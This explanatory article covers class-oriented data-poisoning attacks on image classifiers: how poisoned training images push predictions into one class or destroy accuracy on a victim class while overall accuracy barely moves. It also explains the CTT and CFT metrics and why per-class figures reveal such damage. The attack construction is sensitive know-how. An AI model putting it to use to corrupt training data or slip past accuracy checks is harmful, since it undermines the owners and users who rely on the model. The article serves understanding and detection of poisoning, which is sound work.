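# Class-Oriented Data Poisoning: Gradient-Based Attacks on a Classifier's Accuracy for Individual Classes

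## Background: classifiers, training data and poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker adds altered or mislabelled examples to the training data, and the model's owner unknowingly trains a model that fails as the attacker intended. A poisoning availability attack aims to make the model get ordinary inputs wrong. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, narrowed that aim to individual classes, the categories among which an image classifier chooses. Their class-oriented attacks either make the model assign inputs of every kind to one chosen class or greatly reduce its accuracy on one class while preserving its accuracy on the rest.

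Crude poisoning attacks have happened outside the laboratory. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) recounts how extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. That attack required only false labels, whereas the attacks in the research literature compute the poisoned images themselves.

### From pixels to probabilities

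A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. A classifier combines these with its stored numbers, called weights, to produce one raw score, called a logit, for each class.

A teaching example from Georgia Tech uses a picture with only four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The cat logit is the sum of each pixel value times its weight, plus a constant of 1.1, which comes to −96.8. Another set of weights gives "dog" a logit of 437.9, the highest of the three classes, so the classifier's output is "dog". A neural network stacks many such steps with simple non-linear operations in between, but it also takes pixels as input and produces one logit per class.

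Logits can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Xu, in *Deep Learning*, a university lecture on loss functions, works this through for a picture of a cat:

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
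| cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Softmax keeps the classes in the same order but stretches the gaps between them. A lead of 1.9 in the logits becomes odds of nearly seven to one in favour of the wrong class.

### Two kinds of gradient

The loss measures how wrong such an output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. For the cat picture it is −ln 0.13, or about 2.0. Full confidence in the right class gives a loss of 0, an even spread over three classes gives about 1.1, and there is no upper limit. Users care more about accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right, but training uses the loss because it responds to small changes, whereas accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

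Xu shows how the loss responds to a change in a weight, using a model whose loss is 1.25347 and whose first weight is 0.34. Raising that weight by 0.0001 lowers the loss to 1.25322, a slope of −2.5. The same change to the second weight gives a slope of 0.6, and to the third a slope of zero. The full list of slopes, one per weight, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope, so here the first weight goes up, the second goes down a little and the third doesn't change. The learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. Changing weights one at a time to find their slopes would take far too long in a large network, so software computes all the slopes together by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the layers.

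Each training image contributes to the gradient, pulling the weights towards values that make that image's label more probable. Whoever supplies the image and the label therefore has a small influence on the final weights, and data poisoning exploits this influence.

Nothing in the calculation requires the weights to be the part that moves. Hold them fixed, treat the pixels as adjustable, and backpropagation yields one slope per pixel: how much the loss, or a logit, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack on this. They kept only the sign of each slope and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

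x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image, J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

The four-pixel cat example shows why small changes are enough. If every pixel shifts by one unit, up where the cat weight is positive and down where it is negative, the cat logit rises by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8. In a picture of 3,072 numbers with weights of the same average size, the logit would rise by about 2,150, even though no number changed by more than one. Random noise doesn't have this effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the logit mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a more complex neural network misclassified 89.4%.

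A poisoner uses the same per-pixel slopes to design images for a model to learn from, rather than images for a finished model to classify. This is harder because the effect of a poisoned image appears only after training, so choosing the best images is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another.

### Fine-tuning and the three sets of data

Many developers start with a pretrained model, already trained on a large collection of data, rather than with random weights. They then continue its training on new data, which is called fine-tuning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* uses the term to mean training only the final, classifying part of the network while the layers that extract features from the image stay frozen. Zhao and Lao also start with a pretrained network but train every layer, which is known as end-to-end training.

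Retraining of this kind gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the data. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assume that a typical system is continuously or periodically fine-tuned on data from its own daily operation. Retraining sets can also be small. A hundred bad images make up 0.2% of a training set of 50,000 but 10% of a retraining set of 1,000.

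Developers usually divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, and the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate and when to stop training. They use the test set for neither, so that it can measure the model's final accuracy. In a poisoning experiment, researchers add poison only to the training set. They then run the clean model and the poisoned model on the same clean test images and measure the damage as the difference in accuracy.

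### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

An evasion attack changes the input when the model is used, without changing the model itself. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of black and white stickers placed on a road sign so that a classifier misclassifies it. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues is also an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes during training, and the inputs that the model later gets wrong may be ordinary.

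Poisoning attacks have different goals. An availability attack degrades the model on ordinary inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few particular inputs, perhaps a single photograph, and leaves the model working on everything else. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned data teach the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker must put the trigger on an input to cause the error, so a backdoor attack requires control over some of both the training data and the test data. NIST regards backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both.

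In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compare an availability attack with a backdoor, using three simple classifiers trained on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. In the availability attack, giving a random 20% of the images wrong labels cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.05% to 83.00%, but that of a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, only from 94.75% to 94.00%. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels on some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. The classifiers then assigned at least 98.5% of stamped test digits to class 0 at every poisoning rate from 5% to 20%, while their accuracy on unstamped digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. None of the three was a neural network, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to neural networks.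 But there too, an ordinary availability attack probably lowers the accuracy that developers check, while a backdoor leaves it almost unchanged.

Zhao and Lao count their attacks as availability attacks. The attacks use no trigger and target no particular photograph. Unlike in an ordinary availability attack, the attacker decides how the errors are distributed across the classes.

### What the attacker knows and controls

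An attack's results are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker needed to achieve them. An attacker may know the training data, the architecture (the layout of the network's layers), the weights, and training settings such as the learning rate. In a white-box attack the attacker knows all of these, and in a black-box attack little or nothing, with a wide range of cases in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they show the worst case, which is useful for testing a defence.

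Zhao and Lao's main threat model is close to white-box. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, its settings and the clean training data. They say the method also works for an attacker who has only the architecture and the pretrained weights, which anyone can download if the developer started from a publicly available model. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, craft the poison against it and hope that the poison also works on the real model. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, most black-box poisoning works this way.

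Attackers differ in what they can change as well as in what they know. An attacker who can change labels but not images is limited to label flipping. If the labels come from an outside source, such as a human expert or an antivirus program, the attacker can alter only the images, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. Zhao and Lao let their attacker both craft the image and choose its label. This is arguably their most generous assumption, since a reviewer who looked at the submissions could catch a picture of a frog labelled "airplane". The poison fraction α is the share of the training or retraining set that the attacker supplies. If α = 0.1, then 100 of every 1,000 images are poisoned.

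Poisoned images can enter training data through open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors, according to Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. Deep-learning datasets are too large and varied for anyone to inspect every item. NIST adds that even an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

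### The datasets, and why one class can matter

Zhao and Lao ran their experiments on three standard image collections:

- MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, as greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, deer and truck, and Georgia Tech's *CS 4803 / 7643* course slides put it at 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.
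- ImageNet, in the 2012 competition version, contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

The attacks targeted a different network for each dataset: LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG-9 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. All three designs date from 2016 or earlier. The ResNet-50 trained on clean data classified 74.87% of its test images correctly.

Zhao and Lao illustrate the danger of losing accuracy on a single class with a military image classifier that fails only on missiles. Suppose the classifier has ten classes, with 100 test images in each, and gets 95 right in every class, for an overall accuracy of 95%. An attack that made it misclassify every missile and changed nothing else would lower overall accuracy to 85.5%, a noticeable drop. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, the same attack would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and an operator who checked only overall accuracy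 would see nothing wrong.

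## From overall accuracy to single classes: the attacker's goals

Before 2017, researchers had computed poisoned training data only for classifiers with two classes, such as spam filters. These classifiers can misclassify a given input in only one way, such as by labeling a spam email as legitimate. A classifier of handwritten digits can mistake an 8 for any of nine other digits, and an attacker may care which one.

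### Generic and specific errors

Earlier work distinguished attacks by attack specificity, meaning whether the attacker wants errors on particular inputs (targeted) or on any input (indiscriminate). *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) added error specificity. A poisoning attack is error-generic if any wrong class will do, and error-specific if the attacker wants inputs misclassified as a particular class. The two properties are independent, so an indiscriminate attack can also be error-specific.

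Both goals lead to nearly the same bilevel problem. The attacker chooses poisoned examples, the developer trains on the clean and poisoned examples together, and the attacker scores the resulting model on clean validation data. Only the score differs. An error-generic attacker maximizes the loss on the validation set. For an error-specific attacker, the 2017 paper uses a second copy of the validation set, relabelled with the errors the attacker wants. This attacker minimizes the loss on the relabelled copy, because a low loss means that the model makes those errors.

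Suppose a clean model gives a picture of an 8 a probability of 0.90 for "8" and 0.02 for "3", and the attacker wants 8s classified as 3s. The loss is 0.1 on the true label and 3.9 on the attacker's label. Suppose poisoning then makes the model classify the picture as a 5, with the probability of "8" falling to 0.05 and that of "3" staying at 0.02. The loss on the true label rises to 3.0, so an error-generic attacker has succeeded, but the loss on the attacker's label is still 3.9, so an error-specific attacker has gained nothing.

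The attacker can also leave some true labels in the relabelled set to help keep the model accurate on those inputs. Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrate this with a simple logistic classifier and artificial data in three classes, one of them red and one blue. The attacker wants the model to classify red points as blue and all others correctly, so they relabel the red points "blue" and leave the other labels unchanged. They then add a single training point labelled blue and move it, step by step, to where it most reduces the loss on the relabelled set.

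They then tried an error-specific attack on real digits, again using a logistic classifier, to make it classify 8s as 3s. Adding up to 40 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to about 50%, and most 8s were classified as 3s. The error rate on 3s also rose slightly. The relabelled set contained only 8s, so nothing in the objective protected the other digits, but they were little affected, probably in part because the attacker had made all the poisoned images from 3s and 8s. In a small trial on a neural network, ten poisoned images hardly changed the error rate.

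Errors can follow a pattern even when the attacker doesn't care which ones occur. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, shows this for evasion attacks with a picture of three classes. An attacker who wants any error pushes a blue point into the red region because red is the nearest wrong class, while an attacker who wants the point classified as green has to push it towards green. Poisoning may well behave similarly, with error-generic attacks mostly producing the mistakes that the model was already closest to making.

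### The supplanter and the victim

Zhao and Lao started from classes. They defined two goals, each built around one class that the attacker selects.

In a class-oriented error-generic (COEG) attack, the attacker wants the model to classify all or most inputs as one class, the supplanter. In the paper's example, a military classifier mistakes birds and planes for missiles, which could cause panic or set off an anti-missile system. In a class-oriented error-specific (COES) attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify images of one class, the victim, and stay accurate on the rest. If missiles were the victim class, the classifier would miss real missiles.

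A COES attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged when there are many classes, but a COEG attack usually lowers it sharply. With ten classes of equal size, a model under a perfect COEG attack classifies only images from the supplanter class correctly, so its accuracy is at most 10%. An operator would almost certainly notice this, unless most inputs belonged to the supplanter class.

Real data are often that lopsided. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%, and the clean model's accuracy was 87.6%. If the test recordings had the same mix, a model that labelled every recording "car" would be about 84% accurate. A perfect COEG attack with cars as the supplanter would therefore lower accuracy by only about three percentage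 points.

Dahme's own attack targeted one class, aiming to have trucks classified as cars. Changing the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car" was enough for the model to classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 recordings were 0.5% of the data but about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. Dahme also gives a general bound: destroying accuracy on one class can lower overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the data. This holds as long as the attack doesn't affect accuracy on the other classes and the test data have the same class mix as the training data. But the bound doesn't explain why overall accuracy didn't change. If the clean model had recognised nearly every truck, accuracy should have dropped by about 2.6 points. Either the clean model was already poor at recognising trucks, or small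 gains on other vehicles offset the loss.

### How the names changed meaning

Zhao and Lao use "generic" and "specific" differently from the 2017 paper, so their names for the two goals are easy to misread. A COEG attacker wants every error to land in one chosen class, which Muñoz-González and colleagues called error-specific. A COES attacker, as Zhao and Lao define the goal, wants the victim class's images to be misclassified but doesn't care which wrong class they end up in. This is error-generic in the 2017 sense.

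| Goal | Inputs to get wrong | Where errors should land | Terms of Muñoz-González and colleagues | Name in Zhao and Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | any | any wrong class | indiscriminate, error-generic | ordinary availability attack |
| Everything becomes a missile | all other classes | the supplanter | indiscriminate, error-specific | COEG |
| Missiles go unrecognised | the victim class | any wrong class | targeted, error-generic | COES |
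| 8s become 3s | the victim class | one chosen class | targeted, error-specific | COES, if other digits are spared |

Zhao and Lao seem to use "generic" for errors that affect inputs of all classes and "specific" for errors confined to one class. This is closer to what the earlier literature called attack specificity. In practice, their COES attack also steers the errors toward one wrong class, because it gives all the poisoned images of the victim class the same wrong label. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, they labelled the poisoned trucks "airplane".

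Other work still uses the 2017 meaning. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, published two years after Zhao and Lao's paper first appeared, calls an attack error-specific if the attacker wants a sample misclassified as a specific class. Outside Zhao and Lao's work, "error-specific poisoning" therefore probably refers to the class that samples are misclassified as.

### The objectives in symbols

Zhao and Lao also write their goals as bilevel problems, but the printed equations don't match the descriptions. In the COEG problem, the attacker maximises the validation loss on the true labels, which is the ordinary goal of lowering overall accuracy and doesn't involve the supplanter class. The supplanter's label appears instead in the training step, where the model minimises its loss on every image, clean or poisoned, as though each one belonged to the supplanter class. No real developer trains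 this way, and a model trained like this would learn to assign every image to the supplanter class even without poison.

The COES equations have a similar fault. The attacker maximises the loss that the model would have if every validation image belonged to the victim class. This loss is high whenever the model gives the victim class a low probability, which is correct for images of the other classes. If trucks are the victim class in CIFAR-10, a model that confidently classified every image as an airplane would have a very high loss, but it would also misclassify eight classes that the attacker meant to spare. The training step again replaces the labels of all the data, this time with "non-victim" labels, and it is unclear which one a clean truck image would get.

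These faults don't undermine the experiments, because Zhao and Lao's algorithms work on the logits of individual images and never solve the printed equations. But a correct statement of the goals is still useful for judging how well an attack meets them, and the relabelled validation set from 2017 provides most of that statement.

Let T be the clean training set, P the poisoned images with the labels that the attacker gives them, and V a clean validation set. F(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ for the image x, and L is the loss. The developer trains in the normal way, on whatever labels the data carry:

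θ* = arg min over θ of Σ L(F(x; θ), y), summed over all (x, y) in T and P

This step is the same for both attacks. The attacker controls only P, and affects θ* only through it.

For a COEG attack with supplanter s, the attacker relabels the whole validation set as s and looks for the poison that makes the loss low:

minimise over P: Σ L(F(x; θ*), s), summed over all x in V

For a COES attack with victim v, the attacker wants a high loss on the victim's images and a low loss on all the others:

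maximise over P: Σ L(F(x; θ*), v) − γ Σ L(F(x; θ*), y)

The first sum runs over validation images of the victim class and the second over the rest, with their true labels. The weight γ sets how much the attacker cares about collateral damage, the accuracy lost on classes the attacker meant to spare.

The two sums in the COES objective conflict because all the classes share the same network. If the model learns from poisoned data that certain trucks are airplanes, it may also change its answers for automobiles, which look similar. Zhao and Lao found that poison made from a single class also shifts the model's behaviour on other classes, and concluded that a COES attacker needs poisoned images from several classes. If γ is zero, wrecking the entire model satisfies the objective as well as a precise attack does, while if γ is very large, the attacker does best by leaving the other classes alone,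 even if the victim class then survives. The COEG objective has no such conflict, because the attacker wants every image to be classified as the supplanter class, including the images that belong there.

Cross-entropy makes the balance harder to strike because it has no upper limit. If the model already gives a truck only a 1% probability of being a truck, lowering that to one in a million doesn't change the predicted class, but it adds 9.2 to the first sum. With γ = 1, this would outweigh the added loss from four automobiles whose probability of being automobiles fell from 90% to 10%. An optimiser could therefore improve the attacker's objective by making the model more confident in existing errors, even if this caused new errors on images the attacker wanted to spare.

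The attacker can avoid this by choosing a wrong class for the victim's images, relabelling them accordingly, and minimising the loss on the whole validation set. The loss can't fall below zero, so the attacker gains little from an image that the classifier already assigns to the chosen class. The red and blue example uses this approach. The drawback is that the attacker has to choose the wrong class in advance, and some may be much harder to reach than others.

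### From one input to the whole test set

Most poisoning research has tried either to lower a model's overall accuracy or to make it misclassify one known input, according to *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Attacks on a class fall between these two goals. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) connects the two extremes with a filter function, which returns 1 for inputs the attacker wants the model to misclassify and 0 for inputs to spare. Selecting one input gives a targeted attack, and selecting every input gives an ordinary availability attack. The paper's subpopulation attacks select a group of similar inputs, such as cars of one colour. Selecting all cars gives the COES goal.

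An attacker targeting a single photograph usually has that photograph and can design the poison around it. *Fragile Giants* (2024) points out that a subpopulation attacker instead targets a distribution, meaning inputs of a certain kind that the attacker may never have seen. The same applies to an attacker targeting a whole class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* warns that attacks designed for particular test images shouldn't be expected to work on other images of the same class, so an attacker can't count on ruining a classifier's accuracy on a class by targeting a few of its members.

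In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues divide attacks by scope into four categories. Single-instance attacks affect one input, and single-pattern attacks affect inputs that share a pattern, such as a backdoor trigger. Single-class attacks disrupt all the inputs of one class and preserve performance on the others, while broad-scope attacks affect many classes or the entire dataset. The survey cites Zhao and Lao's paper as an example of a single-class attack. This is right for COES but not for COEG, which damages every class except the supplanter and so is a broad-scope attack. The scope categories also don't capture that COEG directs all the errors to the supplanter class, which distinguishes it from an ordinary availability attack.

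Whether COES is an availability attack is debatable. Muñoz-González and colleagues define an availability violation as one that compromises normal operation, and an integrity violation as one that lets malicious activity escape detection while normal operation continues. They counted their attack on 8s as an availability attack, and Zhao and Lao classify COES the same way. But making a classifier miss missiles while it does everything else correctly seems closer to an integrity violation. The difference matters when a company pays an outsider to train its model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* argues that a dishonest trainer couldn't use an ordinary availability attack, because the customer would check the model's accuracy and reject the model. A COES attack on a small class could pass that check.

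*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) describes a recent variant in which the victim is not one of the classifier's declared classes. The attacker takes images of something the classifier has no label for and adds them to the training data under the label of a known class. The attack succeeds if the model assigns new images of the same kind to that class. Because the model has no correct label for these images, a table of its accuracy on each declared class would not show the attack directly.

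## How damage to each class is measured

To find out which classes an attack has damaged, researchers run the model on labelled test images and count how many images of each true class end up in each predicted class. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix. Suppose a classifier has three classes and a test set of 100 images per class. The clean model gets 90 images of each class right and puts five in each of the other two. An attacker then poisons the training data, and the model loses most of its ability to recognise trucks. The table gives the counts before and after the attack:

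| True class | Classified as airplane | Classified as ship | Classified as truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 airplanes | 90 → 90 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| 100 ships | 5 → 5 | 90 → 90 | 5 → 5 |
| 100 trucks | 5 → 55 | 5 → 5 | 90 → 40 |

Each row holds the images of one true class, and each column holds the images the classifier assigned to one class. (Some authors swap rows and columns.) The correct answers lie on the diagonal, so overall accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of images. It falls from 270 out of 300, or 90%, to 220 out of 300, or 73.3%. The whole loss is in trucks, which overall accuracy alone doesn't show.

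Two other figures describe a single class. Recall, the accuracy within a class, is the diagonal entry divided by the total of its row. Recall on trucks falls from 90% to 40%. Precision is the diagonal entry divided by the total of its column, and measures how often the model is right when it predicts that class. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, treats both as estimates of a probability. Recall estimates the chance that the model classifies an image of the class correctly, and precision estimates the chance that an image belongs to the class when the model assigns it to that class.

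### The change-to-target rate

Zhao and Lao defined one measure for each of their two attacks. The change-to-target (CTT) rate is for the COEG attack, which pushes images into the supplanter class s. For any other class k it is

CTT(k) = (1/Nₖ) Σ ( 1[F(x; θ*) = s] − 1[F(x; θ) = s] ), summed over the test images x of class k

Here Nₖ is the number of test images in class k, θ and θ* are the weights before and after the attack, and F(x; θ) is the class that the model predicts for image x. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An image adds 1 to the sum if the attack changed its prediction to the supplanter class, subtracts 1 if the attack changed its prediction from the supplanter class to another, and otherwise adds nothing.

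The overall rate averages over all classes except the supplanter, weighting each by its number of images:

CTT = Σ Nₖ · CTT(k) / Σ Nₖ, summed over all k ≠ s

With airplane as the supplanter in the example, CTT is (55 − 5)/100 = 50 percentage points for trucks and 0 for ships, an average of 25. The average excludes airplanes because they already belong to the airplane class.

The subtraction removes errors that the clean model already made, but it also caps the rate. The clean model labels 5% of ships and trucks as airplanes, so even an attack that made the model label every image as an airplane would score only 95 points.

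### The change-from-target rate

The change-from-target (CFT) rate is for the COES attack, which destroys accuracy on a victim class. The printed formula is

(1/Nₖ) Σ ( 1[F(x; θ*) = k] − 1[F(x; θ) = k] ), summed over the test images x of class k

This is the accuracy on class k after the attack minus the accuracy before it, so a successful attack gets a negative score. Trucks in the example would get −50. But the tables in the same paper give falls in accuracy as positive numbers, and Zhao and Lao interpret a negative rate as an improvement. Reversing the subtraction makes the formula agree with the tables:

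CFT(k) = (accuracy on class k before the attack) − (accuracy on class k after it)

Trucks now have a CFT of 50 points, and airplanes and ships have 0. The rate is a net figure, so it would also be 50 if the attack changed 60 truck predictions from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right.

Zhao and Lao point out that CFT can't exceed the clean model's accuracy on the class, because accuracy can't fall below zero. A CFT of 60 points means that accuracy fell to zero for a class that started at 60%, but only to 30% for a class that started at 90%.

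Test error also has a ceiling, which is 90% for a perfect COEG attack on ten equally large classes. A model that guesses at random has the same error. The CTT rate distinguishes the two, because it is close to 100 points for the attacked model and below 10 for the model that guesses.

### Where the published figures depart from the formulas

The CTT figures that Zhao and Lao report don't seem to come from their formula. In one CIFAR-10 run, they retrained the model on 100 images, a tenth of them with flipped labels. Test error was 18.95%, the same as for the clean model, so the attack had practically no effect and its CTT should be near zero, but they report 10.35%. Even without an attack, a model assigns about a tenth of the images in a test set with ten equal classes to any given class, most of them correctly. The reported figure is therefore probably the share of all test images that the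 model assigned to the supplanter class, with nothing subtracted. If so, the formula would give about 50 points, not the reported 57.11%, for their own attack with 1,000 retraining images, half of them poisoned. For ImageNet, where each class is about 0.1% of the images, the correction would be negligible.

One MNIST result is inconsistent with both readings of CTT. A flipped-label attack has a reported CTT of 32.85% and a test error of 19.00%. If CTT is the share of other digits' images classified as the supplanter class, nearly 30% of all test images would be misclassified. If it also counts correctly classified images of the supplanter digit, the error would still be at least about 23%. One of the two numbers is presumably a misprint.

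The CFT tables also depart from the formula in their denominators, which affects how to read every number in them. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so each image should change a rate by 0.1 points, but one of the rates for cats is −0.16%. No whole number of images out of 900 gives that rate either, 900 being the approximate class size if the test set had 9,000 images, as the paper describes for its COEG experiments. One image out of 611 gives it, and every other cat rate in the tables is also a whole number of images out of 611. The truck rates all fit a denominator of 874. The best-fitting denominators for the ten classes add up to 8,105, which is exactly the number of test images the clean model classifies correctly, given its accuracy of 81.05% on 10,000 images.

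So Zhao and Lao evidently divided by the number of images that the clean model classified correctly, rather than by the size of the class. Their headline rate for trucks, 51.14%, is 447 images out of 874, while the formula gives 44.7 points, because accuracy on trucks fell from 87.4% to 42.7%. Multiplying a CIFAR-10 rate from the tables by the clean accuracy on that class converts it into points. The rates in the tables can reach 100% for every class, so the stated ceiling applies only to the formula. The paper doesn't print the clean accuracies, but they can be worked out from the denominators, and they range from 61.1% for cats to 90.5% for automobiles.

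### Damage that neither rate registers

In the three-class example, the CFT of airplanes is 0 because the model still recognises 90 of the 100 airplanes. But it now answers "airplane" 150 times instead of 100, and only 90 of those answers are right, so precision for airplanes has dropped from 90% to 60%. Anyone who acts on those answers is worse off. The CTT rate reflects the trucks now classified as airplanes, but it doesn't measure the drop in precision.

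That loss depends on how common trucks are. Opitz shows that precision changes with the mix of classes in the data, whereas recall doesn't. With 20 trucks in the test set instead of 100, and the same error rates, the poisoned model would predict "airplane" 106 times and be right 85% of the time. With 500 trucks, it would predict "airplane" 370 times and be right only 24% of the time. A test set with equal classes can therefore poorly estimate the precision users will lose.

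A perfect COEG attack makes the classifier assign every input to the supplanter class, so the contrast between that class's recall and precision is as large as it can be. Recall is 100%, and precision equals the share of inputs that really belong to the class. A military classifier that labels every object a missile detects every real missile, but if one object in 10,000 is a missile, 9,999 of every 10,000 alarms are false.

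### Why overall accuracy hides the loss of one class

Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, each weighted by the share of test images in its class:

A = Σ wₖ aₖ

where wₖ is the share of class k and aₖ is the accuracy on it. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, use this identity to predict what accuracy an honest contributor of data should report, given the contributor's mix of classes. It also gives the cost of an attack. Subtracting the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it leaves

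drop in A = Σ wₖ · CFT(k)

If the attack affects only the victim class v, every other term is zero and the drop in overall accuracy is w_v · CFT(v). CFT(v) can't exceed a_v, the clean model's accuracy on the class, so the drop can't exceed w_v · a_v. In the example, accuracy fell by a third of 50 points, or 16.7 points. This limit is a little tighter than Dahme's, which is the class's share of the test set alone. If a class makes up 3% of the test set and the clean model gets 60% of it right, an attack that affects only that class can lower overall accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

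An experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) matches this arithmetic almost exactly. In *Federated Art Chase*, they attacked a federated classifier of hand-drawn sketches, which ten participants trained on their own data, sharing only model updates. They relabelled every circle in the participants' training data as a donut, and the model then classified 97.8% of test circles as donuts, compared with 0.6% without the attack. Circles made up a tenth of the 5,000 test images, so overall accuracy should have fallen by about 9.72 percentage points. It fell by 9.70, a difference of one image.

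Overall accuracy often falls by less than the victim class's loss implies, because accuracy may rise for the class that receives the errors. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10. With 40% of the participants malicious, accuracy on dogs fell by 69 points, to zero. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so this loss alone would lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points, but it fell by only 3.9, from 78.3% to 74.4%. A gain on cats may explain the difference. With 10% of the participants malicious, accuracy on dogs fell by 6.1 points while accuracy on cats rose by 3.0, since a model that predicts "cat" more often also labels more of the real cats correctly.

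### The acoustic vehicle study

The same compensation may explain why, in Dahme's study of vehicle sounds, 48 false labels made the model classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars without lowering overall accuracy. Cars are so numerous in these data that a gain of about three percentage points in recall on cars would offset the loss on trucks. Alternatively, the clean model may already have been poor at recognising trucks. It classified almost none of them as cars, so it would have had to mistake many for other vehicles, such as buses or trams. Dahme doesn't report the clean model's recall for trucks, so the published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

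The experiment was also small. The training set contained about 182 trucks. The test set probably contained 39, since one reported rate, 94.87%, is 37 out of 39. Each truck would then account for 2.6 percentage points. Dahme tested a single compact network, and with only three training runs, the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 88.4% to 100%. The success rate was 94.9% with either 48 or 96 relabelled trucks. The paper reports 192 relabelled trucks at the highest poisoning rate, more than the training set contained, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Dahme, the paper's only author, is chief technology officer and a partner at Hack VC, a venture-capital firm.

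The sketch experiment is a reason for caution about Dahme's figure of 48 labels. Dahme needed to relabel only about 26% of the training trucks. When Perifanis and Pavlidis relabelled 21% of the circles, the share of test circles classified as donuts stayed at 0.6%, and relabelling 64% raised it to just 12.6%. The sketch classes were of similar size, whereas cars outnumbered trucks by about thirty to one, and the sketch model kept its feature-extracting layers frozen. These differences could account for much of the gap, but someone should repeat Dahme's experiment before anyone treats 48 as the typical number of labels needed to destroy a class. The bound on overall accuracy doesn't depend on the experiment.

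### Averages that give every class the same weight

Macro recall is the plain average of the class recalls. Opitz recommends it for comparisons that shouldn't depend on how common each class is, and it would make an attack on a rare class much easier to see. The vehicle data have six classes, so if an attack reduced one class's recall from 100% to zero, macro recall would fall by 16.7 points, however rare the class was. With 1,000 classes, the same loss would lower it by only 0.1 points.

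When the test classes are all the same size, macro recall equals accuracy, so it adds no information. This weakens one conclusion of Khan and Abusaqer, who reported accuracy and macro averages for their poisoned digit classifiers but no figures for single classes. Their macro-F1, which combines the precision and recall of each class and then averages over classes, fell together with accuracy, and they inferred that flipping labels had done broad damage instead of affecting only a few classes. But the two also fall together in the three-class example, where the attack sharply lowers recall only on trucks, with macro-F1 dropping from 90% to 72% and accuracy from 90% to 73%. Khan and Abusaqer flipped labels at random, so the damage probably was broad, but their averages don't demonstrate it.

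### Attack success rate

Few papers have adopted CTT or CFT. The usual measure is the attack success rate. For an attack that relabels one class as another, this is normally the share of the victim class's test images that the poisoned model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In the three-class example it is 55%, because the model classified 55 of the 100 trucks as airplanes.

| Measure | Images it covers | Errors it counts | Subtracts the clean model's rate | Value in the example |
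|---|---|---|---|---|
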